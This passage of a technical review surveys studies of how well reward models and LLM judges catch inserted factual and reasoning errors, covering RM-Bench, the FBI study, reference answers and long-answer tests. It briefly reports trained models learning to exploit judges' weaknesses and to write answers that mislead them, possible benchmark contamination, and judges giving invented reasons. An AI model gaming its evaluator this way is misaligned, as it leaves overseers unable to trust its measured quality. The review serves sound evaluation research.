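When also shown the original response, GPT-4o identified the error in 26 cases and Claude in 32. The second copy makes the task much easier because the judge can look for the difference and then decide which version is true. Even so, GPT-4o gave invented reasons for its choice in 13 cases and Claude in 16. At least 10 of GPT-4o's 36 correct choices and at least 5 of Claude's 37 lacked a correct account of the error. Pairwise accuracy therefore overstates how often these two judges, both from 2024, found the mistake.

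### How RM-Bench sets style against correctness

Unlike KUDGE, which keeps the style of the two answers nearly the same, RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger's cat example, varies it systematically. Liu and colleagues gave each question a right answer and a wrong one, each in three styles. Most of the originals were detailed answers from GPT-4o, formatted in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a plain detailed version, and summarized that version to make a concise one. In the benchmark's chat section, which covers general factual questions, concise answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and detailed ones average between 350 and 490.

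Three right versions and three wrong versions make nine pairs for each question. The benchmark groups them by which side has the more elaborate style:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three pairs in which the right answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy covers the pairs with matching styles, and hard accuracy covers those in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. A reward model that always chose the more elaborate answer, and chose at random when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard accuracy. A model that responded only to correctness would score about the same on all three.

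Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average of the nearly 40 reward models in the original test. It scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard ones. These averages combine four very different parts:

| Part | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety | 97.7% | 96.1% | 93.4% |

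The safety part tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal when a request is harmful and a real answer when the request only sounds harmful. One response refuses and the other answers, so a reward model can pick the right one without finding a mistake in either. Excluding the safety part lowers the average hard accuracy from 46.6% to 31%.

The 28.4% accuracy in mathematics comes from 529 questions, so chance cannot explain it. This classifier chose a more elaborate wrong solution over a plainer correct one more than 70% of the time. Its 65.9% accuracy on normal pairs shows that it could distinguish right from wrong to some extent, but the more elaborate style usually outweighed correctness. The same happened with factual errors in chat, where accuracy fell from 80.0% to 33.9% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

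The two classifiers from the Korean study did much better on RM-Bench. On chat pairs with matching styles, OffsetBias-RM-8B scored 80.7% and FsfairX scored 72.1%, compared with 42.6% and 38.9% on the falsified Korean answers. They may have learned more of the facts that come up in English. The pairs in RM-Bench also differ by more than the error. For example, the detailed wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat leaves out the year of the thought experiment, so a classifier could score the right answer higher because it has more information. Length may have the opposite effect, since the detailed wrong answers in chat are on average about 16% longer than the detailed right ones. Neither study separates these influences, so 80% is not a reliable estimate of how often a classifier of that period detected a small factual error.

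### Implicit rewards and separate quality ratings

Liu and colleagues also compared classifiers with language models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), whose implicit rewards served as scores. They took pairs of models with 13 billion parameters, one of each kind, trained on the same four sets of preference data. The DPO models had the higher average accuracy each time, by between 2.0 and 5.3 percentage points. The results by difficulty are less uniform:

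| Preference data | Classifier, normal | DPO, normal | Classifier, hard | DPO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 61.4% | 63.0% | 49.7% | 69.6% |
| StackExchange | 60.3% | 63.0% | 23.7% | 37.2% |
| Nectar | 55.5% | 64.3% | 45.4% | 25.4% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.2% | 60.2% | 15.5% | 29.5% |

The DPO models always did better than the classifiers when the two responses matched in style, though sometimes only slightly. On hard pairs, they did better when trained on three of the datasets and much worse when trained on Nectar. The choice of preference data affects how a model responds to style at least as much as the choice between a classifier and DPO.

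The DPO model with the highest hard accuracy, 69.6%, scored only 53.6% on easy pairs. A model that ignored style would do equally well on both, so this one favoured the plainer answer. Because this bias can raise hard accuracy, a high score on hard pairs means little without the score on easy pairs.

The advantage of the DPO models also depended on the reference model. When the researchers used only the trained model's probabilities, accuracy fell below that of the matching classifier on all four datasets. This is probably because the raw probability of a text depends heavily on its length and on how common its wording is. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes much of that effect.

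Another approach is to rate correctness and style separately. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large reward model from 2024, gives each answer one rating for correctness and another for verbosity. If this worked, right answers would receive higher correctness ratings than wrong ones regardless of length. Liu and colleagues plotted both ratings and found that right and wrong answers were clearly separated only for safety. In mathematics and code, their correctness ratings largely overlapped.

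The model nevertheless reached 56.1% on hard pairs, almost ten points more than the Skywork classifier, but its accuracy was lower than the classifier's on normal pairs (71.4%) and easy pairs (81.0%). Its scores seem to have depended less on style without becoming more sensitive to errors. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) offers an explanation for the low normal scores of such models. When two answers have the same style, their ratings for verbosity and complexity should be almost equal and cancel out. Because training is imperfect, these ratings differ somewhat, which adds noise to the total score. Even a little noise can reverse the order if the correctness ratings are close.

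### When preferring the longer answer is a mistake

Only the chat part of RM-Bench contains inserted errors. Liu and colleagues prompted a language model to add them, and people confirmed that the right answers were correct and the wrong ones contained an error. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers picked one right and one wrong answer by checking the result against a known solution or running the code, so these errors are natural. Malik and colleagues found that natural errors are harder for reward models than errors a model makes on instruction, which may partly explain why normal accuracy is higher in chat than in mathematics and code. But the subjects also differ, so the RM-Bench results are not enough to confirm this explanation.

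The chat part is also small. The first version of the paper gives its size as 183 questions in one place and 129 in another. Its chat percentages fit 183 questions with three comparisons each. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports 1,327 questions in the released benchmark, which leaves 129 for chat after subtracting the other three parts. So the original chat results probably come from a larger set than the one researchers use now. With 129 questions, a score of 80% is uncertain by about four points either way if the three comparisons for each question are independent, and by about seven if they tend to come out the same. A gap of a few points between two models on this part is not good evidence that one detects more factual errors.

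A more basic problem is that detail has value. Suppose someone asks which sea the Danube flows into. One answer gives the Black Sea in a single line. The other describes the river's course, cities and shipping at length, but gives the Caspian Sea. The longer answer is clearly worse, because it is wrong about the one thing the person asked. But if it named the right sea and only got the river's length wrong, many readers would still learn more from it than from the single line, so a reward model that scores it higher is not obviously mistaken.

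RM-Bench records whether an answer contains an error, but not how severe the error is. In chat, some hard pairs compare a correct answer of 40 tokens with a mostly correct one of more than 400, and some of the classifiers' failures on such pairs may be defensible. The standard is clearer in mathematics and code, where more explanation or neater headings do not make up for a wrong result or a failed test. The scores of 28.4% and 30.7% are therefore the best evidence that style outweighed correctness, even though those parts of the benchmark contain no inserted errors.

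Summarizing a wrong answer to make its concise version could also have removed the error, and the researchers describe no check for this after the rewriting. If this happened, it would lower easy and normal accuracy but not hard accuracy, because no hard pair includes a concise wrong answer.

Features other than length and Markdown can distract a reward model. Liu and colleagues mention a reward model that strongly preferred code without any explanation, and they suspect that stock phrases such as "think step by step" may also raise some scores. A reward model could do equally well on easy, normal and hard pairs and still respond to such features.

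Hard accuracy seems to matter for training. The researchers used each of four classifiers to train a copy of the same language model. The classifiers with higher hard accuracy in chat produced language models whose results depended less on length and formatting. The researchers also compared benchmark scores with the trained models' performance in mathematics, code and safety, and found a correlation of 0.55. With only four classifiers, this is weak evidence, and the correlation is not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

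### Scores of newer classifiers

The results so far describe models from 2024. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a new series of classifiers on 26 million preference pairs and compared them with older ones on RM-Bench. The first two models in this table are from 2024:

| Classifier | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
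| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, matches an older model more than a hundred times its size on hard pairs. Within the Qwen3 group, increasing the size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters barely changed accuracy on easy pairs but raised it by 15 points on hard pairs and by almost eight points on normal pairs. The larger models are therefore less affected by style and also detect more errors when the styles match.

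These figures are not directly comparable with those in the original RM-Bench paper, which gives its four parts equal weight. Liu, Zeng and colleagues appear to have weighted every question equally, so that mathematics makes up 40% of the total and safety another third. For the older classifier internlm2-20b-reward, hard accuracy is 50.7% in the original paper and 62.8% in the newer one. Weighting the original results by the number of questions gives about 62%. The same calculation raises Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B from 46.6% to about 51%, which is a fairer comparison with the new models' scores. The improvement is still large. The Qwen3-8B model, which *Rufus-Air* uses for training, gets 70.1% of hard pairs right, but it scores the more elaborate wrong answer higher in the rest.

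The highest figure, 93.5%, may overstate that model's ability. The model had the same training data as the one above it in the table, plus about 14 million pairs that the developers had discarded and then reused with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) notes that RM-Bench's questions and answers had been public since October 2024, but the training data for the new series were not public. Nobody outside the team could therefore check whether the two overlapped.

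Wang looked for indirect evidence in another benchmark, JudgeBench, where 154 prompts ask for the letter of the chosen answer to be written five times in a row. Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters from the answers, which should not affect a model that judges the content. Four Skywork classifiers of the same size lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The model trained with the extra data lost 13.6 points, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%, and scored lower than the version trained without that data. It had apparently learned something about JudgeBench's format, and the same could be true of RM-Bench.

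The version without the extra data lost no more than the others, so its 86.5% is the safer estimate of what a good classifier could do in 2025. But the Qwen3 model, with the same preference data and number of parameters, scored 16 points lower on hard pairs. Wang suggests that some of the advantage could come from overlap between the benchmarks and the Llama base model's training data. Overlap seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two Llama versions scored 84.6% and 87.9% on the factual questions of RewardBench 2, which appeared only shortly before the new series.

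In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) still described the series as the state of the art in resisting the influence of length and formatting. The paper's own baseline shows that a newer model is not always better. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a 9-billion-parameter classifier on an openly available Skywork dataset from 2024. It scored 42.4% on hard pairs with the four parts weighted equally, about four points below Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024.

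In early 2025, generative judges that reason before they answer did much better on hard pairs than classifiers. *RM-R1* (2025) reports 74.4% for its 14-billion-parameter judge, compared with 44.8% for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. Liu and colleagues later reported 80.2% for DeepSeek-R1. The best new classifiers have closed most, and perhaps all, of this gap without writing any reasoning.

### Newer tests with inserted facts

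RM-Bench does not measure the effect of adding a false statement while holding the amount of detail fixed. Nikulkov gives a small example of such a test, using a 32-billion-parameter classifier from 2026 that was trained to give a meaningful running score at every word. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the classifier gave the highest final score to the plain answer "Rome".

Adding "also known as The Eternal City", which is true, lowered the score at first, but the score partly recovered by the end of the phrase. Adding "also known as The City of Love", a nickname for Paris, lowered the score, as did adding "GA", which changes the answer to a town in the US state of Georgia. The two nicknames are almost the same in form and length, so the true one serves as a control for the false one. This classifier also scored the shortest correct answer highest, unlike most classifiers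 in the original RM-Bench test. But this is a single question about very well-known facts that a model of this size should get right.

*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) uses a similar control on a larger scale. For each of 100 prompts, it pairs two copies of a long answer, one with false statements inserted and the other with harmless statements inserted at the same places.

### Less weight on style or better detection of errors

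A developer can raise hard accuracy by reducing the influence of style, without making the reward model any better at recognizing errors. The experiment by Wang, Donoway and Murfet shows the difference. They changed how much each preference pair counted in training, with the explicit aim of improving results on hard pairs at the expense of easy ones. A second version set separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and the two kinds of safety question:

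| Classifier | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| First version | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Second version | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

In the first version, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Normal accuracy, which depends least on style, fell slightly. The classifier favored the more elaborate answer less, but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second version lost less on easy pairs and gained a little overall, but its score on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the first.

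The loss on easy pairs deserves more attention than an average suggests. When a reward model fails on a hard pair, it picks a wrong answer that may at least be more informative, but when it fails on an easy pair, it picks an answer that is both wrong and less detailed than the right one. Such failures rose from about 12% to 26% of easy pairs in the first version. Trading accuracy on easy pairs for accuracy on hard ones helps if the wrong answers that the reward model will have to compare tend to be more elaborate than the right ones, and does harm if the right answers tend to be more elaborate.

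When the answers all have a similar style, as they often do when they come from the same language model, easy and hard accuracy matter little, and normal accuracy is the most useful of the three figures. Liu and colleagues used normal accuracy for code because models tend to format code answers in the same way. By that measure, the new Skywork models did improve. Their best results with matching styles are 95.0% and 96.9%, compared with 80.0% for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best of the older classifiers in the same comparison.

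## Language models that write out a judgement before scoring

A generative judge, unlike a classifier, can write about an answer before scoring it. If the answer about the Danube says the river ends in the Caspian Sea, the judge can first write down where it does end, then use that sentence when scoring. It can also redo the multiplication if the fencing solution gives 2 × 19 as 36.

A language model that writes out a judgement before scoring can still fail to penalise an inserted error. It may praise the response without mentioning the error about the Caspian Sea, or it may identify the error and still give the response the same score as the correct version.

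### The FBI study

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, looked for both failures. They used 500 prompts covering long-form writing, factual questions, detailed instructions and reasoning problems. GPT-4-Turbo answered the prompts, then edited its answers to introduce 22 categories of error. Graduate students compared the edited answers with the originals and counted an edit as an error only if the edited answer deserved a lower score.

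The resulting set, called FBI, has 2,400 altered answers. Of these, 1,884 contain errors and 516 contain harmless changes, which serve as a control. Some of the harmless changes were failed attempts to insert an error. The others were paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked a sample of these paraphrases.

The five judges all date from 2024 or earlier and are now several generations old. The researchers tried the most methods with GPT-4-Turbo. In some, they gave it a rubric (a scoring guide) or a single criterion, such as whether the answer contained made-up content. This table gives the share of errors it missed with eight of the methods:

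| Method | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits that changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, score only | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 17% |
| One answer, explanation then score | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 29% |
| The same, with a rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 4% |
| The same, with a criterion and a rubric | 86% | 76% | 77% | 37% | 3% |
| Two answers, verdict only | 73% | 52% | 83% | 36% | 7% |
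| Two answers, explanation then verdict | 77% | 46% | 67% | 35% | 26% |
| The same, with a criterion and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 28% |
| One answer, with a reference answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 37% |

When the judge scores a single answer, a miss means that the inserted error did not lower the score. When the judge compares the original with the altered answer, the researchers show the pair in both orders, and a miss means that the judge failed to choose the original in at least one of them. When the judge has a reference answer, a miss means that the altered answer got full marks.

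Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that the judges missed more than half of the errors on average. The most sensitive of GPT-4-Turbo's five single-answer methods missed 48% of all 1,884 errors, and the other four missed 58% to 69%. The other judges did worse. When each judge wrote an explanation before scoring a single answer, GPT-4-Turbo lowered its score for 46% of the factual errors, Gemini 1.5 Pro for 27%, Claude 3 Opus for 16% and Llama 3 70B for 12%. GPT-4-Turbo may have had an advantage because it wrote the original answers and the errors.

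The results for harmless edits, the control group, make the benefit of written explanations look doubtful. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain before scoring raised the share of factual errors it penalized by 13 points, from 33% to 46%, but it also raised the share of harmless edits that changed the score by 12 points. When the model compared two answers, explaining first raised the share of factual errors it caught by 6 points and the share of harmless edits that changed the result by 19 points. The explanations may mainly have made the results more variable, so that they changed more often after any edit. Rubrics made the judge's scores much steadier, which could similarly explain why they seemed to make it less sensitive.

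### Which errors the judge missed

The next table breaks down GPT-4-Turbo's misses on facts and reasoning. The single-answer column is for explanation then score, and the pairwise column is for the method with a criterion and rules:

| Error | Single answer | Pairwise | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact replaced by a related falsehood | 51% | 39% | 1% |
| Wrong name | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| False statement added | 56% | 36% | 3% |
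| Wrong number | 59% | 40% | 8% |
| Fact negated | 46% | 27% | 0% |
| Important fact removed | 64% | 87% | 52% |
| Calculation slip | 23% | 27% | 4% |
| Number miscopied from the question | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Only the final answer wrong | 44% | 34% | 1% |
| Wrong unit | 21% | 48% | 13% |
| Wrong formula | 22% | 33% | 1% |

Reasoning errors were easier to catch than factual ones, probably because checking a calculation takes no outside knowledge. The model still missed 44% of the cases where the final answer contradicted the working above it.

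Omissions were hard to catch with every method. The pairwise method did especially badly on them, probably because its criterion for factual questions was whether an answer contained made-up content, and removing a fact doesn't add any. The judge missed 87% of omissions in pairs with the criterion and 65% without it.

The other two groups varied even more. When judging single answers, GPT-4-Turbo missed 10% of the edits that made a text incoherent but 80% of the spelling mistakes. It also had trouble with answers that made unjustified assumptions about the request. When comparing pairs, it preferred the altered version both times in 65 of 81 cases.

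### Naming an error without deducting for it

When an inserted error did not lower the judge's score, Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo check whether the judge's explanation reported any mistake. For the simple method of explaining and then scoring, it found a reported mistake in 140 of 904 explanations (15%). Counting these as detections would lower the overall miss rate from 48% to 41%. In most misses, therefore, the judge failed to find the error rather than finding it and not deducting for it.

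When GPT-4-Turbo had to judge factual answers only on whether they contained made-up content, it lowered the score for 127 of the 483 errors and reported a mistake without lowering the score for another 111. With the simple method, the counts were 220 and 21. The totals are almost the same (238 and 241, about half of the errors), so the instructions seem to have changed how often the judge deducted for an error more than how often it found one. These counts are rough because GPT-3.5-Turbo checked the judgements for any reported mistake, not specifically the inserted one.

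Mao and colleagues describe two cases from 2026 in which a newer judge named the main error in a student's solution but still gave it too many marks. They attribute this more to how the judge awarded marks than to how well it found errors.

A score can also fail to match the assessment because of bad arithmetic. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o marked the parts of two legal essays separately and then added the marks up wrongly, getting 4.60 instead of 4.80 and 3.50 instead of 3.70. Using a program to add up the marks would prevent this mistake, but not correct a part that the judge marked too highly.

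A judge can also object to a faulty answer for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer relies on a clause that has since been replaced. When shown both versions of the clause, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model objected to 62% of the faulty answers and a Gemma model to 76%. Counting only objections that the clause was no longer in force, the figures fell to 33% and 24%. The judges also objected to many of the matching correct answers. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because a human checker agreed with the automatic marking of these reasons in only 35 of 50 cases. But the drop is consistent with the earlier Korean results, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked the right answer but invented a reason.

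### One answer or two

As in the Korean tests, comparing two nearly identical answers shows the judge where to look for an error. If it is given only one answer about the Danube, it has to check every claim, including the sea named in the answer.

A criterion and rules helped GPT-4-Turbo less than one might expect. With them, it returned verdicts on 476 of the factual pairs. It chose the original in both orders 278 times and the altered answer in both orders only twice. It called the two equal 68 times, and in the other 128 cases its verdict depended on the order. Counting half of the equal and inconsistent verdicts as correct gives a pairwise accuracy of about 79%.

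Smaller judges may need side-by-side comparison more than larger ones do. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) found that small models were close to guessing when they scored one piece of reasoning at a time, and much steadier when they compared two.

In practice, a judge rarely gets two near-identical answers to compare. Comparing answers also takes more calls to the judge than scoring them. If a training algorithm samples eight answers to a prompt, scoring them takes eight calls, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair is compared in both orders.

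Training on near-identical pairs can still help a judge that will later score single answers. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) points out that labelled answers to different questions differ in many ways at once, so the labels don't show which difference mattered. Adding pairs built from the same examples raised a small judge's average score by 2.5 points, to 90.4, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

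### Judging with a reference answer

A reference answer is a correct answer that the judge can consult, so its task becomes comparing two texts rather than recalling the truth. In the FBI study, GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual errors when it had a reference.

That figure overstates the benefit. GPT-4-Turbo also withheld full marks from 37% of the harmless edits, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 67% and Llama 3 70B from 87%. Llama seemed to catch almost every error because it hardly ever gave full marks. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically as a judge, withheld full marks from only 38% of the answers with factual errors but from 62% of the harmless edits. GPT-4-Turbo's improvement was probably real. It withheld full marks from factual errors 52 percentage points more often than from harmless edits, compared with about 17 points when it scored without a reference.

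The reference was also unusually good, because it was the original answer that the researchers had altered. Comparing the two therefore revealed the error, as it does with a near-identical pair. An independently written reference would differ from the answer throughout and might not mention the fact in question.

Models can judge badly even when they are given a suitable reference. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave models short reference answers to trivia questions, and many of them sometimes rejected an answer that matched the reference word for word. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a harder task, in which GPT-4o was given the correct legal analysis and marked legal exam papers. It gave the best paper 90 points and the worst 85, while the human examiners scored a strong paper 29 points higher than the weakest.

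*RAVEL* (2026) found that a high-quality reference improved its judge's accuracy more than any other part of the set-up, adding 36 points on one writing task. But someone has to write a correct answer for every prompt, and a single reference doesn't cover all the good answers to an open-ended question. Lin and colleagues had their judge use its own answer as a reference, but this doesn't help when the judge would make the same mistake as the response it is scoring.

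A judge can check an answer against source documents instead of a reference answer. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, falsified a claim in a set of passages, for example changing a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%, and had language models answer questions from the altered passages. The models repeated the false claim in their own words, so the answers had no traces of editing. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked each answer against the original passages.

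When an answer plainly adopted the false claim, the judges flagged it in 85% of 1,212 verdicts. When an answer gave both the true and the false value, they flagged it only 67% of the time. In 42 verdicts on answers that kept the true value, they never flagged one. The judges did much better than the 2024 judges, which had to rely on memory, but they still missed 15% of the plain contradictions even though they had been given the evidence.

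### Judges from 2025 and 2026

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that makes edits that should reverse a judge's verdict, as well as edits that should not affect it, such as paraphrases or extra blank lines. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On two tests of whether an answer was harmful, the judges gave the new correct verdict for an average of 50% and 63% of the answers edited to reverse it.

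These results are weak evidence about small errors, because the edits reversed the whole answer and concerned harmfulness instead of facts. Most tests also used only ten examples. The researchers conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than changes in meaning do, but their control weakens this conclusion. When the judges scored student essays from 1 to 6, they gave the expected score 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes, and only 38% of the time when the essays were unchanged. Much of the apparent sensitivity to layout could therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

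In early trials on records of AI agents at work, Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often disagreed with the score it returned, so Dev and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for that test instead. Neither Opus 4.5 nor any of the other models had this problem. The finding was incidental, but it bears directly on whether a model that notices an error also deducts for it.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges, with a medium amount of reasoning before each verdict. The edits that should lower a score included false and unsupported claims, as well as broken formatting and unmet requirements. On general conversations scored from 1 to 10, GPT-5.6 Luna lowered its score for 63% to 65% of the worsened answers, depending on which model had written the edits, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 65% to 69%.

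Harmless edits moved these judges' scores by more than one point only 6% to 12% of the time, but the comparison is lenient because any fall in the score counted as detecting a worsened answer. The school mathematics problems avoid this difficulty, since the judges could only answer correct or incorrect. On these problems, the two judges caught 41% to 68% of the worsened solutions, and harmless edits changed fewer than 1% of their verdicts. These models raise far fewer false alarms than the FBI judges but still miss many faults.

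Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, used smaller edits. They changed one passage in each of 200 research reports, and two trained annotators checked each pair. The judges scored each version alone, and a judge succeeded only if the original got the higher score. These are the results for the 83 edits that involved fabricated claims, bad citations or missing evidence:

| Judge | Original scored higher |
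|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.1% |

With 83 edits, each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. Ties also count as failures, so GPT-5.4's 34% does not mean it usually scored the faulty report higher. But a judge whose scores varied at random would often score the original higher by luck. Without the number of ties, even the top result could reflect real detection in half the pairs or little more than chance.

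When GPT-5.4 scored short passages of the reports separately with a rubric, its success rate across all types of report error rose from 38% to 55%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 33% to 57%. Rubrics improved the results on reports for every judge compared, whereas in the FBI study rubrics had made GPT-4-Turbo less likely to lower its score. Asking for written reasoning as well as a rubric mainly helped the stronger judges, and judges did best when they compared two versions after writing out their reasoning.

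*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge should write its critique before or after its verdict. It used two judges, the larger of which had 20 billion parameters. Giving the verdict first produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. The researchers suggest that a weak judge that writes the critique first may get it wrong and then follow it. But giving the verdict first also made the judges more likely to say that an answer met a requirement, so they rejected fewer of the answers that did not.

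Training a judge to reason seems to help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning, and the reasoning judges were better at judging both single answers and pairs. Models trained against the non-reasoning judges learned to exploit those judges' weaknesses. Models trained against the reasoning judges also earned high scores from a stronger judge, but partly by learning to write answers that misled it.

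## The length of the answer and the position of the error

If a three-sentence answer says the Danube flows into the Caspian Sea, the error is a large part of what the reward model reads. In a 6,000-word essay, the same error is one sentence among several hundred correct ones. *Long-form RewardBench*, published in March 2026, includes a test of whether reward models still detect such errors in long answers. The test adapts the needle-in-a-haystack method, in which researchers hide a sentence in a long text and check whether a language model can find it.

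The researchers drew 100 prompts at random from their benchmark, leaving out mathematics because an inserted error would disrupt the reasoning around it. Gemini 2.5 answered each prompt at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then inserted a false statement into one copy of each answer and a similar true statement at the same place in another. GPT-4o wrote the statements to fit the surrounding text. A second set used harmful phrases and harmless counterparts. The two sets have 7,200 pairs in total. A reward model gets a pair right if it prefers the copy without the error or the harmful phrase.

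### How many errors each pair contains

The paper gives the number of insertions as the answer's length divided by 1,000, so an answer of 8,000 tokens gets eight. This could mean eight errors in the same copy, or eight separate pairs with one error each. If all the errors went into one copy, there would be one pair for each prompt, length and set, or 1,600 in total. With one error per pair, the total is

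$$100 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 8) \times 2 = 7{,}200$$

which is exactly the reported number. The researchers also group their results by the position of the error, which makes sense only if each pair has a single position. So each pair almost certainly contains one error.

The longer answers therefore contain the same amount of error in more text. A reward model could reasonably deduct less for one mistake in 8,000 tokens than for one in 1,000, but pairwise accuracy counts any positive margin as a success. If accuracy falls with length, either the reward model is missing errors or other influences on the score outweigh them.

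Each set has 100 pairs at 1,000 tokens and 800 at 8,000. Splitting them by both length and position leaves about 100 pairs in each group, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. Only the broad trends are reliable, and the evidence on position comes mostly from the longer answers.

### Why a judge might miss errors in the middle

The tests covered one generative judge, GPT-4o, and one classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, both from 2024. GPT-4o was relatively accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as the answers grew longer. It also did worse on errors in the middle of an answer than on errors near the beginning or end. The classifier's accuracy depended less on length, but it caught errors near the end most often.

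GPT-4o judged false statements that it had written, and the construction steps include no check that each statement was false. Both problems could change its overall accuracy, but they are less likely to explain the trends, because GPT-4o wrote the statements the same way for every length and position.

The researchers link the judge's results to a known weakness called "lost in the middle", in which language models tend to make poor use of information far from either end of a long text. A newer study of nine models, *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang and Cui, 2026), also found this weakness. In texts of 8,000 tokens, repeating a task from the middle at the end brought accuracy to within four percentage points of that for tasks placed at the end. The models could evidently do the tasks, so the tasks' position was a large part of the problem. In the first five models tested,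 76% of wrong answers to tasks in the middle matched the surrounding filler text, compared with 22% for tasks at the end. A judge with the same weakness might base its verdict on the correct sentences around an error.

Evidence from error detection itself is less clear. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into Chinese financial documents and asked language models to find them. They conclude that errors are hardest to find in the middle and easiest at the end. Averaging their results for nine mostly small models gives 7.1 out of 100 for the beginning, 6.5 for the middle and 10.4 for the end. Seven of the nine did best at the end, but the average for the middle was barely lower than for the beginning, and GPT-3.5-turbo did best in the middle.

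Longer documents were also harder. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 58% and 60% on short research reports, 29% on legal documents and 10% on bond prospectuses. Length may not explain all of this difference, because the types of error varied too. Contracts had conflicting clauses, for example, while research reports had more wrong dates and calculations. *Long-form RewardBench* avoids this problem by using the same prompts at every length.

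Splitting the financial documents into shorter pieces did not reliably help. It raised recall and lowered precision when the prompt asked for every type of error at once, and did the reverse when the prompt asked for one type at a time. Many of the errors were contradictions between distant paragraphs, which a model cannot detect if it reads each piece separately. In *Time to REFLECT*, newer judges did much better when they scored short passages of a report with a rubric. Length may therefore still be a problem for them, although the rubric also helped.

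Training on longer text may help a judge. *Long-form RewardBench* divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained classifiers and judges on each group. The judges tended to do better on the benchmark after training on longer answers, while the classifiers did about equally well at every length. This result comes from more than two models and supports the difference found in the needle test, though the benchmark measures general preferences rather than detection of inserted errors.

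The needle test lengthened only the answers. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward models also largely do not assess whether an answer agrees with a long context, such as the history of an AI agent's work. A classifier that handles long answers may still fail to judge whether they agree with a long context.

### Ties when a judge scores answers one at a time

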